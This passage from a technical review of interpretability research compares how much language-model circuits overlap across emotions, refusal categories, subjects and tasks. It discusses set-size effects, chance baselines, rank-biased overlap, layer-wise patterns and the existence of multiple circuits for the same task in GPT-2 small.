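Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, compared anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The model responded to 480 short descriptions of everyday events, following instructions such as "Always reply in anger". For each event, the researchers subtracted the average activation across the six emotions from each emotion's activation. They then averaged these differences over all the events to get a direction for each emotion.

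Wang and colleagues scored each neuron by how far its output moved the residual stream along an emotion's direction. They scored each attention head by how much setting its output to zero changed the stream's position along that direction. They then selected 560 components for each emotion's circuit, taking more from the layers that most affected the final emotion. The average overlap between emotions was 0.056 for neurons and 0.454 for heads, which they describe as a combination of emotion-specific neurons and shared attention pathways.

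The figures look different when compared with the overlap expected by chance. The model has 229,376 neurons but only 672 heads. If heads and neurons each made up half of a circuit, it would contain 280 of each, which is 42% of the model's heads. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they used the overlap fraction or the Jaccard index, so the table gives the chance level for both.

| Unit | Reported overlap | Overlap fraction by chance | Jaccard index by chance |
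| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | 0.454 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Neurons | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |

On these assumptions, emotions share at least 45 times as many neurons as expected by chance, while their overlap in heads might be barely higher than chance. The true split between heads and neurons was probably uneven, which would change the exact values. But the gap between 0.056 and 0.454 isn't enough by itself to show that heads are shared and neurons are specific.

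The researchers' definition of the directions also favours heads over neurons. They subtracted the average of the six emotions, so the six directions add up to zero before rescaling. A neuron writes along a single line, so if its activation keeps the same sign, it can't push the stream towards all six emotions. A neuron that makes every reply more emotional would score close to zero on each. A head can write towards anger on one prompt and fear on another, so it can rank highly for both. This constraint is weaker than the one for personality traits, because a neuron can still push the stream towards two or three similar emotions. Anger and disgust had similar activations in this model, as did sadness and fear.

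The interventions support the choice of neurons better than the choice of heads. In Llama, zeroing the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply weakened the emotion, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. When the researchers repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, zeroing one selected head per layer reduced the emotion score by 62 to 153, depending on the emotion, but zeroing one random head per layer reduced it by 129. The selected heads had a larger effect than random ones only when the researchers zeroed more of them. The researchers did not disable one emotion's components and measure another emotion, so these experiments don't show whether the overlapping components have the same function for each emotion.

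Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, used a neutral comparison instead. They showed the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct a picture expressing one of four emotions and a matching picture from which an AI image editor had removed the emotion. The text accompanying each picture described a neutral event. With this comparison, an attention head that responds to emotion in general can rank highly for all four emotions.

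Zhang and colleagues scored each head by patching its activation from the emotional run into the neutral run and measuring how far this moved the attention output of a later layer towards the direction for that emotion. They did this separately for layer 19 and layer 35, the last layer. For layer 19, few heads were important for all four emotions, but sadness, anger and fear shared a group of heads. For layer 35, many heads were important for every emotion. They infer that the model gathers emotional cues with fairly specialised heads and then expresses them through a common pathway.

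This contrast is useful because the model, unit and scoring rule stayed the same and only the target layer changed. The common pathway may not be specific to emotion, though, because the heads that the emotions share attend mainly to parts of the image and might carry any visual detail into the model's description. Pairs of images that differ in something unemotional, such as the weather, would test this. The mixture of specialised and common heads resembles the one that *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* found for different types of relation.

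### Refusals for five kinds of harm

Refusals have the highest average Jaccard index among the studies of these concepts. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compared five categories of harmful request in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content. They used EAP-IG to rank 126,976 output channels, each of which is one of the 4,096 numbers that an MLP block adds to the residual stream, and kept the top 20% (25,395 channels) for each category.

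The average Jaccard index between two categories was 0.571, which corresponds to an overlap fraction of about 73%. The index expected by chance is about 0.11. Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that refusals rely on one largely shared set of components rather than a separate mechanism for each category.

The overlap was similar for all pairs of categories, with an index ranging from 0.540 for hate and legal to 0.609 for health and legal. This narrow range suggests that most of the sharing has a common cause, which might be the method itself. The scores compared the same request followed by either a refusal or a compliant reply, and the openings of those replies came from the same two lists for every category. Channels that respond to the topic of a request would do much the same in both runs and score low. Channels that respond to the wording of a standard refusal would score high in every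 category.

The chance level of 0.11 is also too low a baseline, because the selected channels are concentrated in the first few layers and the last one. If 60% of each set came from seven of the 31 layers, two sets drawn at random with that distribution would have an index of 0.22. This is still far below 0.571, so a preference for certain layers explains only part of the overlap. A better control would be an unrelated choice between two standard openings, such as a formal and an informal greeting, scored in the same way.

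### Which figures are comparable

The table lists the overlap figures for the four families. The baselines for Wang and colleagues assume an even split between heads and neurons.

| Study | Unit and set size | Selection rule | Overlap | Available baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamboa and colleagues, bias | 500 neurons (0.11–0.14%) | Effect on the gap between a stereotyped answer and an alternative | Fraction of 0.11–0.81 | About 0.001 by chance; 0.07–0.31 between languages |
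| Chandna and colleagues, bias | Top-ranked edges | EAP, against a near-neutral group or occupation | Minimal or none | Same bias reworded: minimal for nationality, substantial for gender |
| Harada and Hamada, personality | 10% of neurons | One trait against the other four | Jaccard far below 0.053 | 0.053 for independent draws; roughly 0.02 for random orderings |
| Wang and colleagues, emotions | Neurons, within a circuit of 560 components | One emotion against the average of six | 0.056 | About 0.001 by chance |
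| Wang and colleagues, emotions | Heads, within the same circuit | One emotion against the average of six | 0.454 | 0.42 (fraction) or 0.26 (Jaccard) by chance |
| Zhang and colleagues, emotions | Top-ranked heads | Emotional image against a neutral version | Layer 19: mainly among negative emotions; layer 35: among all four | None |
| Kasliwal and colleagues, refusals | 20% of MLP output channels | EAP-IG, refusal against compliance | Jaccard of 0.571 | 0.11 by chance |

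Few of these rows can be compared directly. The two most extreme results, for personality and refusals, both come from 8-billion-weight Llama models and large sets of MLP units. But the personality rule penalises anything that the variants have in common, while the refusal rule selects for a contrast that is identical in every category. The difference between the two results therefore can't show that refusals are more unified than personality traits.

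The neuron overlap figures for biases and emotions come from sets of similar size, roughly 0.1% of the model. But only the emotion study subtracted the average of the variants, so its lower overlap is not evidence that emotions are more separate than biases. The two studies of emotion in attention heads also differ in their baselines and tasks. One asked a model to express an emotion, while the other tested how a model responds to emotion in a picture.

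The bias neurons are easier to compare with Han and colleagues' reasoning tasks, because both studies ranked MLP neurons by their estimated effect on an answer and kept about the top 0.1%. The averages of 29–52% for social bias are higher than the roughly 23% shared by two reasoning tasks in the same domain, though the common instruction and answer type probably explain some of the difference.

Comparisons within a study are safer, such as the one between languages and dimensions of bias or the one between layers 19 and 35. To measure the effect of the selection rule directly, researchers could add neutral replies to the six-emotion experiment and rank the same neurons twice for each emotion, first against the neutral replies and then against the other emotions.

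## How overlap changes with set size and depth

Nearly every overlap figure so far comes from a single set size, and a different size could have given a very different result, partly because the overlap expected by chance grows with set size. If each set contains the top k of a model's N components, the overlap fraction expected by chance is k/N. When k equals N, each set is the whole model, so the fraction is 1 for any two tasks. An overlap curve plots the overlap fraction at every k, which avoids relying on one set size.

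### Two invented cases

Suppose we rank a model's 1,000 components by their importance to each task. For one pair of tasks, the top 20 components are shared, and the next 80 are specific to each task. For another pair, the top 20 are specific to each task, and the next 80 are shared. The remaining 900 components in each ranking don't matter to the task and are in random order.

| k | Overlap by chance | Overlap, shared components first | Overlap, specific components first |
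| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At k = 500, each set contains the task's top 100 components plus 400 of the other 900, so a component outside the top 100 has a 4/9 chance of being included. When the shared components come first, both sets contain the 20 shared components, about 71 of the 160 specific ones and about 162 of the 820 that matter to neither task. The overlap is therefore about 253 out of 500, or 0.51. The same calculation for the other pair gives about 272, or 0.54.

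At k = 20, the first pair of tasks appears to use identical components, while the second pair appears to share none. At k = 100, the second pair appears four times as similar as the first. At k = 500, both pairs appear to share half their components, which is almost exactly the overlap expected between two random sets.

### Reading a shared core from the curve

The simplest correction is to subtract the k²/N components that two random sets would share. For the first pair, the excess is 19.6 components at k = 20, 10 at k = 100 and 3 at k = 500. For the second pair, it peaks at 70 when k = 100. The height of the peak is roughly the number of shared components, and the k at which it occurs is roughly how far down the rankings they extend.

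This subtraction removes too much, because places filled by the shared core are not available for chance matches. Suppose instead that $c$ components are in both sets and that each task fills its other $k - c$ places at random from the rest of the model. The number shared is then

$$s = c + \frac{(k-c)^2}{N-c}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{Ns - k^2}{N + s - 2k}$$

For the second pair, the estimated core is about 80 components at both k = 100 and k = 500, although the raw overlap falls from 0.80 to 0.54. For the first pair, it is 20 at k = 20 and 12 from k = 100 onwards. The estimate drops because the two groups of 80 specific components share no members, while two random groups of that size would share six or seven.

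If the shared core has a definite edge, its estimated size rises as the set size k grows and then levels off. The estimate is best read soon after it levels off. At k = 500, random variation alone would change the number of shared components by about 8 and the estimated core by about 30, which is more than the whole core of the first pair. If an unrelated pair of tasks is available, it is better to subtract that pair's overlap than the overlap expected by chance.

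### Whole components and neurons from 1% to 30%

Li and Subramani repeated their six-task comparison with K, the percentage of units kept for each example, at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. For whole components scored with EAP-IG, they describe the overlap as stable, with an average Jaccard index between 0.36 and 0.80 for each model once K reaches 5%. However, the way overlap changes with K differs between models.

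The average numbers of shared and unshared components in Llama-3.2-3B give this approximate picture:

| K | Components per circuit | Shared by two tasks | Shared by chance | Overlap fraction | Estimated core |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 6 | 2–3 | Under 0.1 | 0.4 | 2–3 |
| 5% | 28 | 17 | 1 | 0.6 | 17 |
| 10% | 58 | 30 | 5 | 0.5 | 29 |
| 20% | 131 | 77 | 24 | 0.6 | 72 |
| 30% | 209 | 147 | 62 | 0.7 | 138 |

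The estimated core does not level off within the top 30% of components, so the sweep gives no sign of a core with a clear boundary in that range. Any figure for the core's size depends on the cutoff, including the 17 components that all six tasks share at K = 10%.

At K = 10%, the shared components seemed to be mostly MLP blocks, but in larger sets most are attention heads. Llama-3.2-3B has only 28 MLP blocks, so at K = 30% about 120 of the 147 shared components must be heads. Two random sets of heads of the same size would share about 50.

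The growth depends partly on the scoring method. With RelP, the estimated core in the same model grows much more slowly, from 27 at K = 10% to 58 at K = 30%, but it still doesn't level off.

In Gemma-2-2B, the Jaccard index is about 0.5 at K = 5%, rises to nearly 0.8 at K = 10%, and falls to about 0.6 at 20% and 30%. At K = 10%, the circuits contain most of the model's 26 MLP blocks and hardly any heads, so they can differ very little. Looking only at K = 10% would therefore make Gemma seem much more unusual than it is.

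Neuron overlap stays low throughout, with an average index of at most 0.12 in every model. The large differences in circuit size that lower the index at K = 10% persist in smaller and larger sets.

The share of one circuit's neurons that another circuit contains is more informative here. On average, another task's circuit contains about 1% of the addition neurons at K = 1% and 10% at K = 20%. Random sets of the same sizes would contain about 0.1% and 3%. Overlap with addition rises as the sets grow, but relative to chance it falls from about eleven times the expected level to about three times.

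These sweeps average all 15 pairs of tasks, so they can't show whether related tasks keep overlapping more than unrelated ones. Li and Subramani report the pairs separately only at K = 10%, where the two ARC tasks have the highest or nearly the highest overlap in each model, with an index of 0.76 to 0.96 for whole components.

### Requiring components to recur more often

Set size also depends on P, the share of a task's examples in which a unit must appear. Raising P from 50% to 100% cuts the EAP-IG circuits of whole components to about a third of their size, but at K = 10% their overlap barely changes in most models. This is evidence against the shared components being reliable and the specific ones mostly noise, because a stricter threshold would then have removed the specific ones first and raised the overlap.

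With RelP, the average overlap falls from about 0.38 at P = 50% to nearly zero at P = 100%. This could mean that the components each task needs on every example are specific to that task. But RelP circuits shrink much faster as P rises, so the overlap at P = 100% is calculated from very small sets, and one or two components can determine its value.

Neuron circuits shrink fastest as P rises. Raising P from 50% to 75% cuts them to between a fifth and a tenth of their size, and they are nearly empty at 100%. A curve over P therefore reflects both how consistent each task's units are and how many of the consistent ones another task also uses.

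### Related and unrelated tasks from 0.05% to 5%

Han and colleagues kept related and unrelated pairs apart in their sweep, which makes it the better test of whether the gap survives. They recalculated the overlap among their 46 tasks at four set sizes:

| Top neurons kept | Jaccard index, same domain | Jaccard index, different domains | Ratio | Index by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
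| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

Related tasks overlap more than unrelated ones at every set size (p < 0.0001 each time), but the gap narrows from 10.4 percentage points to 3.9 as the sets grow. It narrows mainly because overlap between unrelated tasks more than quadruples, while overlap between related tasks doesn't fall much.

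Han and colleagues note that some narrowing is mathematically expected, because any two large sets drawn from a limited pool must overlap. But chance explains only part of the narrowing, since the index for unrelated tasks rises by 7.8 points between the smallest and largest sets, while the chance level rises by about 2.5. Even if the top 5% of neurons all came from half of the layers, the chance level would be 5.3%, about half of the observed 10.2%.

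The rest fits their explanation that the highest-ranked neurons are the most specific to a domain, while neurons that many tasks use are less influential and rank lower. In that respect, unrelated tasks resemble the invented pair whose specific components rank first. Whole components in Llama-3.2-3B show a different pattern, since unrelated tasks already share 17 of their top 28.

In the ablation results, the gap between same-domain and cross-domain effects narrows with set size when measured as a ratio but widens when measured as a difference. Han and colleagues repeated the cross-ablation experiment on Qwen2.5-32B at the same four sizes. Disabling the top 0.05% of another task's neurons lowered a task's accuracy by 15.0 points if the two tasks were in the same domain and by 1.2 points if they weren't. With the top 5%, the losses were 43.0 and 16.6 points. The ratio therefore fell from 12.9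 to 2.6, while the difference grew from 13.8 to 26.4 points.

Li and Subramani's specificity gap for neurons instead fell as K rose, for example from 26.8 points at K = 10% to 14.8 at K = 30% with RelP. Their models were much smaller than Han and colleagues', and they set neurons to zero rather than replacing them with values from an alternative prompt, as Han and colleagues did. At K = 30%, the CopyColors circuit covers 18% of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, and zeroing that many probably damages performance on most tasks.

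### Overlap at one k, with an exact null

Pandere and colleagues fixed k in advance and calculated the exact probability of their overlaps arising by chance. They compared sets from the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model on one task, rather than sets for two behaviours. In the task, the prompt contradicts a fact the model knows. They asked whether tuning replaces the components that resolve this conflict or only changes how strongly those components act.

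If two sets of $k$ components are random draws from $N$, the probability that they share exactly $s$ is

$$P(s) = \frac{\binom{k}{s}\binom{N-k}{k-s}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The p-value is the sum of these probabilities from the observed number up to $k$. The two versions of Llama-3.2-3B shared eight of their top ten heads out of 672, and the probability of sharing eight or more by chance is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Sharing just two of ten would give a p-value below 0.01, so the exact test can rule out chance but can't show that most of a circuit survived.

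The researchers decided in advance to count a set as preserved if its Jaccard index was above 0.6 and as replaced if it was below 0.3. The head sets were above 0.6, but the classification of the edge sets depended on k.

| Model | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
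| Gemma-3-4B | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

At k = 10, all three models look the same and pass. At the chosen cutoff of 50, only Llama passes. The researchers say all three would look low at k = 1,000, but every value there is still above their threshold of 0.3. Chance can't explain these curves, because random sets of 1,000 edges would hardly overlap in models with 87,000 to 390,000 edges.

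Llama's result is also very close to the threshold. Its index of 0.613 means the two versions shared 38 of their top 50 edges, and sharing 37 would have given 0.587. Fixing k beforehand stops researchers from choosing the most favourable cutoff, but it doesn't make the result at that cutoff robust.

### Rank-biased overlap

Rank-biased overlap replaces the single cutoff with a weighted average of the whole curve. If $f(d)$ is the overlap fraction at k = $d$, then

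$$\text{RBO} = (1-q)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} q^{\,d-1} f(d)$$

A lower $q$ puts more weight on the top of the list. Pandere and colleagues set $q$ to 0.9, which gives about 65% of the weight to the first ten values of k and over 99% to the first 50.

On this measure, Gemma's edges score as high as Llama's (0.83), although Gemma has a lower Jaccard index at both k = 20 and k = 50. Gemma's most important edges stayed important after tuning, and the changes were slightly lower in the ranking. For heads, the three models scored between 0.72 and 0.80.

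The measure suits questions about the most important components, but it can miss a large shared core, so one summary number can't replace the curve. If the shared components in the two invented cases always come in the same order, the pair that shares 20 of its top 100 components, all at the top, scores about 0.97, while the pair that shares 80, all lower down, scores about 0.03.

### What distorts the curve

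The most predictable effect comes from noise, which pulls the overlap curve towards the chance line even if the two tasks use identical components. Components far down a ranking often have nearly equal scores, so a different sample of prompts would reorder them. Researchers can check for this by plotting the same curve for rankings from two halves of one task's data. Once that curve falls to the level of an unrelated pair of tasks, larger values of k add no information about sharing.

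Components near the cutoff can drop out of the top k without changing what they do. In Qwen, 72 edges were in the top 50 of at least one of the two versions of the model, and 65 of them pushed the answer in the same direction in both. Much of the apparent change at k = 50 may therefore come from small shifts in rank that move edges across the cutoff.

A bias shared by both sets of scores raises the measured overlap. If a method gives high scores to early layers or to components with large outputs, the overlap between two unrelated rankings will stay above chance at every set size, even where the scores are irrelevant to either task.

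A fixed k also gives tasks the same set size even when their effects are spread over different numbers of components. Suppose task A's scores halve every 10 ranks and task B's halve every 50. With k = 100, A's set captures 99.9% of the total score but consists mostly of components that contribute little, while B's set misses a quarter of the total score.

Researchers can instead keep enough components to account for a fixed share of the effect. Birardi and Paulo (2026) did this in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* with attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to a model's output on one prompt. The graphs for Gemma-2-2B typically had 600 to 5,000 nodes. Keeping the features that made up 95% of the total influence usually left 200 to 700, though 1,182 remained for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

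Choosing sets that account for the same share of the effect makes them comparable in influence but unequal in size. In the example with halving scores, 90% of the effect takes 33 components for A and 166 for B, so their Jaccard index can't exceed 0.20. Dividing the number of shared components by the size of the smaller set would avoid that limit.

Two sets of features with equal influence can also differ in function. Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model name a different state's capital by suppressing some features and amplifying others. This worked for 72.8% of pairs when they chose features by concept, but for only 4.2% when they chose the most influential features until the total influence was the same. A set with most of the measured influence may therefore still lack a particular ability.

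Percentages are also hard to compare when the units differ. For sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani took the top 10% of the features that had a score on each example, not of the whole dictionary. The resulting circuits averaged 226 features, while the neuron circuits averaged 2,242 neurons. The two kinds of circuit were about equally specific, with gaps of 28.3% and 29.7% of baseline accuracy, so the same percentage can give sets that differ greatly in size but have similar effects.

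### Overlap by layer

Changing the set size often changes which layers are compared. In Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits, the components selected at K = 1% were mostly in early and middle layers, while larger circuits were spread more evenly across layers. Addition in the two Gemma models was an exception: its top 1% of components were mostly in the last few layers. A change in overlap as the set grows can therefore be partly an effect of depth.

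In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the set size fixed and compared layers. They gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct questions from 14 subjects, such as chemistry, law and history, and took the 500 most active MLP neurons in each layer for each subject. That is about 4.5% of a layer, so random sets would have an overlap fraction of about 0.045 on average.

At layer 5, nearly all pairs of subjects had high overlap. At layers 15 and 25, similar subjects still shared many neurons but dissimilar ones shared far fewer, and this difference was clearest at layer 25. At layer 35, near the end of the 36-layer model, overlap rose again and the difference between similar and dissimilar subjects became less distinct.

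This pattern fits a model that first processes all text in similar ways, then handles the subject matter, and finally prepares an answer in a common format. Some of the pattern could also come from how it was measured. Pan and colleagues read activations at the last token of the prompt, which is probably the same for every subject, and little information about the subject can have reached that token by the early layers. The questions are also multiple-choice, so neurons in the late layers may be preparing to output an answer letter.

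The study ranked neurons by average activation rather than by effect on the answer, so a neuron that is highly active on any text will be in every subject's top 500 whether or not it affects the answer. Amplifying each subject's top neurons one layer at a time improved accuracy on validation questions in 21 of the 36 layers, with the largest gain (1.17 points) at layer 18. Amplifying them in all 36 layers at once reduced test accuracy from 31.6% to 29.4%. The study didn't amplify one subject's neurons while testing another, so it can't show whether the middle layers are where subjects need different neurons.

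Han and colleagues ranked neurons by estimated effect and found a similar separation in the middle-to-late layers. Neurons for all four domains were concentrated there, but they were largely different neurons for each domain. Only language had a substantial number of neurons in early layers. The reasoning tasks may still share early processing, because this study also scored neurons only at the last token, and much of the processing in early layers happens at earlier tokens.

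Attribution graphs may help explain early sharing. Birardi and Paulo found that early features in Gemma-2-2B mostly respond to the content of the prompt, while features that promote a particular next word appear later. For example, one feature in the model's first layer responds to "iPhone" wherever it occurs. Two prompts with the same wording but different answers should therefore share more early features than late ones. However, this contrast is partly a result of the labelling, because the researchers counted a feature as promoting a word only if it was in layer 7 or later.

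Tasks can also share late features if their outputs are alike. For example, a layer-20 feature that promotes the word "capital" could be useful for any prompt where that word comes next. If late overlap depends largely on whether the tasks have similar answers, that would explain why overlap rose again at layer 35 for multiple-choice questions, and why the study of emotional images found more common heads when it targeted the last layer.

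When top-ranked components cluster in certain layers, the chance level needs to take that into account. If layer $\ell$ has $n_\ell$ components and each task selects $k_\ell$ of them, random sets with the same distribution share

$$\sum_\ell \frac{k_\ell^2}{n_\ell}$$

components on average. Suppose a model has ten layers of 100 components, and each task takes 50 from layer 8 and spreads another 50 evenly over the rest. Random sets would then share about 28 components, while the usual formula gives 10. An overlap of 30 out of 100 would look like three times the chance level, although nearly all of it would come from both tasks relying on layer 8.

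## Shared heads that do different work, and different circuits that do the same work

An overlap figure only counts the components that two tasks share. To draw conclusions about mechanisms from this count, researchers have to assume that a shared component does the same thing in both tasks and that each task has only one circuit. Experiments published in 2026 cast doubt on both assumptions.

### Identical facts, different questions

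In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett told models whether an arrow runs from point A to point B, from B to C, and from A to C. One question asks whether the arrows from A to B and from B to C both exist, which would make a path from A to C. Another asks only about the arrow from A to C. The rest of the prompt is identical, so any difference in what a component does must come from the question.

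The researchers followed three attention heads at increasing depths, H1 to H3, and one later point in the residual stream. They measured importance by replacing a component's output with its average and recording how far the right answer's lead fell. They also measured influence, which is a head's effect on a later component instead of on the answer. To do this, they pushed the head's output in both directions along the line that separates the two questions:

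$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+} - z_j^{-}}{2\delta}$$

Here $z_j^{+}$ and $z_j^{-}$ are the positions of the later component $j$ along its own line after pushing head $i$ by $+\delta$ and $-\delta$. Positions and pushes are in standard deviations, and $\delta$ was 2.

Influence changed with the question in all five models, which had 1.5 to 14 billion weights. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, for example, H1's influence on H3 rose from 0.011 for the path question to 0.024 for the direct arrow, and its influence on H2 rose from −0.015 to 0.001. An overlap count would not show these changes, because a top-k set records only whether a head is present.

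Mohapatra and Bassett also report that influence changed more than importance. They treated the six influence values as one vector and the four importance values as another, and measured how far each rotated when the question changed. The influence vector rotated 0.8 to 30 degrees further than the importance vector in all four models they compared.

This comparison is weak because the residual-stream point accounts for at least 97.8% of the importance vector's squared length. Suppose that point has an importance of 20 and three heads have 1, 0 and 0. If the heads' values change to 0, 1 and 0, a different head matters, but the vector rotates by only 4 degrees. When the researchers left out the residual-stream point, influence rotated more than importance in two models and less in the other two. None of those differences was distinguishable from zero.

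### Switching the fact that a head responds to

A second experiment edited the model's activations while keeping even the question fixed. The prompts numbered the facts, and some asked whether the arrow in Fact 1 was present while others asked about the arrow in Fact 2. For Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the researchers computed the average difference in the residual stream between the two questions. They then took prompts that asked about Fact 1 and added this difference before layer 12, from the token that names the fact to the end of the prompt. They also tested the reverse edit.

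After the edit, both models switched to the other fact's answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts implied different answers. They kept the right answer on all 512 prompts where both facts implied the same one, so the edit didn't simply reverse the output. Random edits of the same size changed no answers.

To see what the heads responded to, the researchers changed one fact at a time and measured the squared change in each head's output. The prompts in this table all ask about Fact 1:

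| Model and head | Fact 1, before edit | Fact 1, after edit | Fact 2, before edit | Fact 2, after edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, H2 | 81.6 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 83.5 |
| Gemma, H3 | 16.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 16.7 |
| Qwen, H2 | 23.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen, H3 | 63.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 66.3 |

After the edit, each head responded to Fact 2 about as strongly as it had responded to Fact 1. Most other heads in the later layers switched too.

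This shows that the same heads can carry different information, but they may still be doing the same computation, because a head that passes on whichever fact the model has selected would produce the same table. Since so many later heads switched together, the selection probably happens before the information reaches them.

The effects on later components are better evidence of a changed role. The edit moved the pattern of influence towards the pattern for the other question, reducing the squared distance between them by 93% in Gemma and 77% in Qwen. For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett also built two linear maps from changes in H2 to changes in H3, one with the edit and one without it. They then altered a fact at H2 and used the maps to predict H3's response. The map built for the condition being tested had 54% less error than the average of the two maps in Gemma, but only 5% less in Qwen.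 Compared with predicting no response, that map reduced error by 82% in Gemma and only 19% in Qwen.

The researchers also tested versions of both models that they had fine-tuned on graph questions. The task was to determine whether two arrows were both present, so one arrow could affect the answer only if the other was there. They added the same change to H2 whether or not the other arrow was there. H3's squared response was 1.4 times as large in Gemma, and 1.5 times as large in Qwen, when the changed arrow could affect the answer. After the researchers adjusted for random changes, the Gemma result held for one arrow and slightly reversed for the other.

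Neither H2 nor H3 appears essential to the answer, since restoring either head's original output undid only 0.6–1.6% of the answer switch. But a head can appear in two circuits while carrying different facts in each and affecting later heads differently, much as the shared heads Pandey studied wrote in different directions for facts and opinions.

### Two circuits for one task

Low overlap is also hard to interpret. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched GPT-2 small for circuits that do the same task with different edges. They used DiscoGP, a method that learns which edges to keep by gradient descent instead of ranking them. Each edge $e$ has an adjustable number $l_e$, and $\sigma(l_e)$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1 that rises with the chance of keeping the edge. The search minimises

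$$F + \lambda_1 S + \lambda_2 C + \lambda_3 O$$

The first three terms favour a circuit that performs the task ($F$), has few edges ($S$) and leaves the rest of the model unable to perform it ($C$). The $\lambda$ values set the weight of each of the other terms relative to $F$. Chen and colleagues added the overlap term:

$$O = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

where $R$ contains the edges of a circuit they have already found and $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model. Reusing an edge from $R$ now has a cost, so the search tends to keep it only if the benefit to the other terms is large enough. The researchers tested each circuit with every other edge set to zero. They call a circuit that works in isolation like this a sheaf.

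For IOI, the name-completion task, one circuit had 1,158 edges and another had 1,289, each less than 4% of the model's edges. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges and had a Jaccard index of 0.041, compared with about 46 edges and 0.019 for random sets of the same sizes. On eight other benchmarks, covering grammar and Python code, pairs of circuits had Jaccard indices of 0.05 to 0.11, and each circuit was at least 91% accurate.

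The two IOI circuits overlap much more in nodes than in edges, with a node index of 0.642. But they contain 68% and 73% of the model's nodes, so random sets of those sizes would have an index of about 0.54. The circuits would seem largely the same if only nodes were reported, and almost entirely different if only edges were.

### Twenty circuits and a three-edge core

Chen and colleagues then repeated the IOI search 20 times with the penalty. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. The researchers interpret this as evidence against a common core.

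The same figures can support the opposite conclusion, because the circuits reused edges far more than random sets would, despite a penalty for doing so. Adding more sets to a comparison can only shrink their intersection and enlarge their union. Twenty random sets of this size would be expected to have no edge common to all of them and to cover about 14,300 edges in total, nearly twice as many as these circuits did.

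The common edges also work by themselves. A circuit of 11 edges, taken from the intersection of several IOI circuits, got over 90% of prompts right. Within it, Chen and colleagues found three edges that reached 86.7%, running from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output.

The three-edge circuit may get the answer by counting names. Earlier research on GPT-2 small classed the circuit's attention head as a negative mover, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to. In this circuit, the head receives nothing from the prompt that could direct its attention, so it probably spreads its attention fairly evenly. The wrong name occurs twice in the prompt and the right name once, so the head would lower the wrong name's logit more. The full model may use a different method.

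Chen and colleagues argue that no single one of the three edges is necessary. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two names. When they excluded all three edges, their search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full IOI task.

Splitting the prompts by the order of the names did yield accurate circuits without the three edges, but it also changed the task. The answer is always the first name in one group and always the second in the other, so a circuit can rely on position alone, without detecting which name is repeated. These circuits are therefore weak evidence that the original task has no core.

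### Whether the model uses both circuits

The researchers also propose a theory of why many circuits should exist. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable sets of outputs, at least two circuits must give nearly the same outputs. With enough extra circuits, some pair with nearly the same outputs will also share few edges. Small differences in the logits don't change the answer if the top choice leads by a wide enough margin.

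This argument shows that two circuits can match each other, but it takes an extra assumption to conclude that they match the full model. The guarantee also fails with enough prompts, because the number of possible output combinations grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The proof treats each head and MLP block as one removable part, so GPT-2 small has 156 parts and at most $2^{156}$ circuits. Even if each prompt had only two distinguishable outputs, 156 prompts would allow $2^{156}$ combinations, enough for every circuit to behave differently. The case for multiple circuits therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

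Chen and colleagues argue that the extra circuits are not backups, which do little until researchers disable the main components, because their circuits are already present and active when the model runs normally. They also point out that circuits vary without any penalty. The circuits from two ordinary DiscoGP searches for IOI, started from different random values, had an index of only 0.185. ACDC's circuits changed when the researchers reordered the heads within each layer, even though that order has no meaning.

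But a circuit can work in isolation without the intact model relying on it. Setting about 96% of the edges to zero gives the remaining components inputs they never normally receive, and the search can select edges that happen to work under those conditions. The three-edge circuit may be an example.

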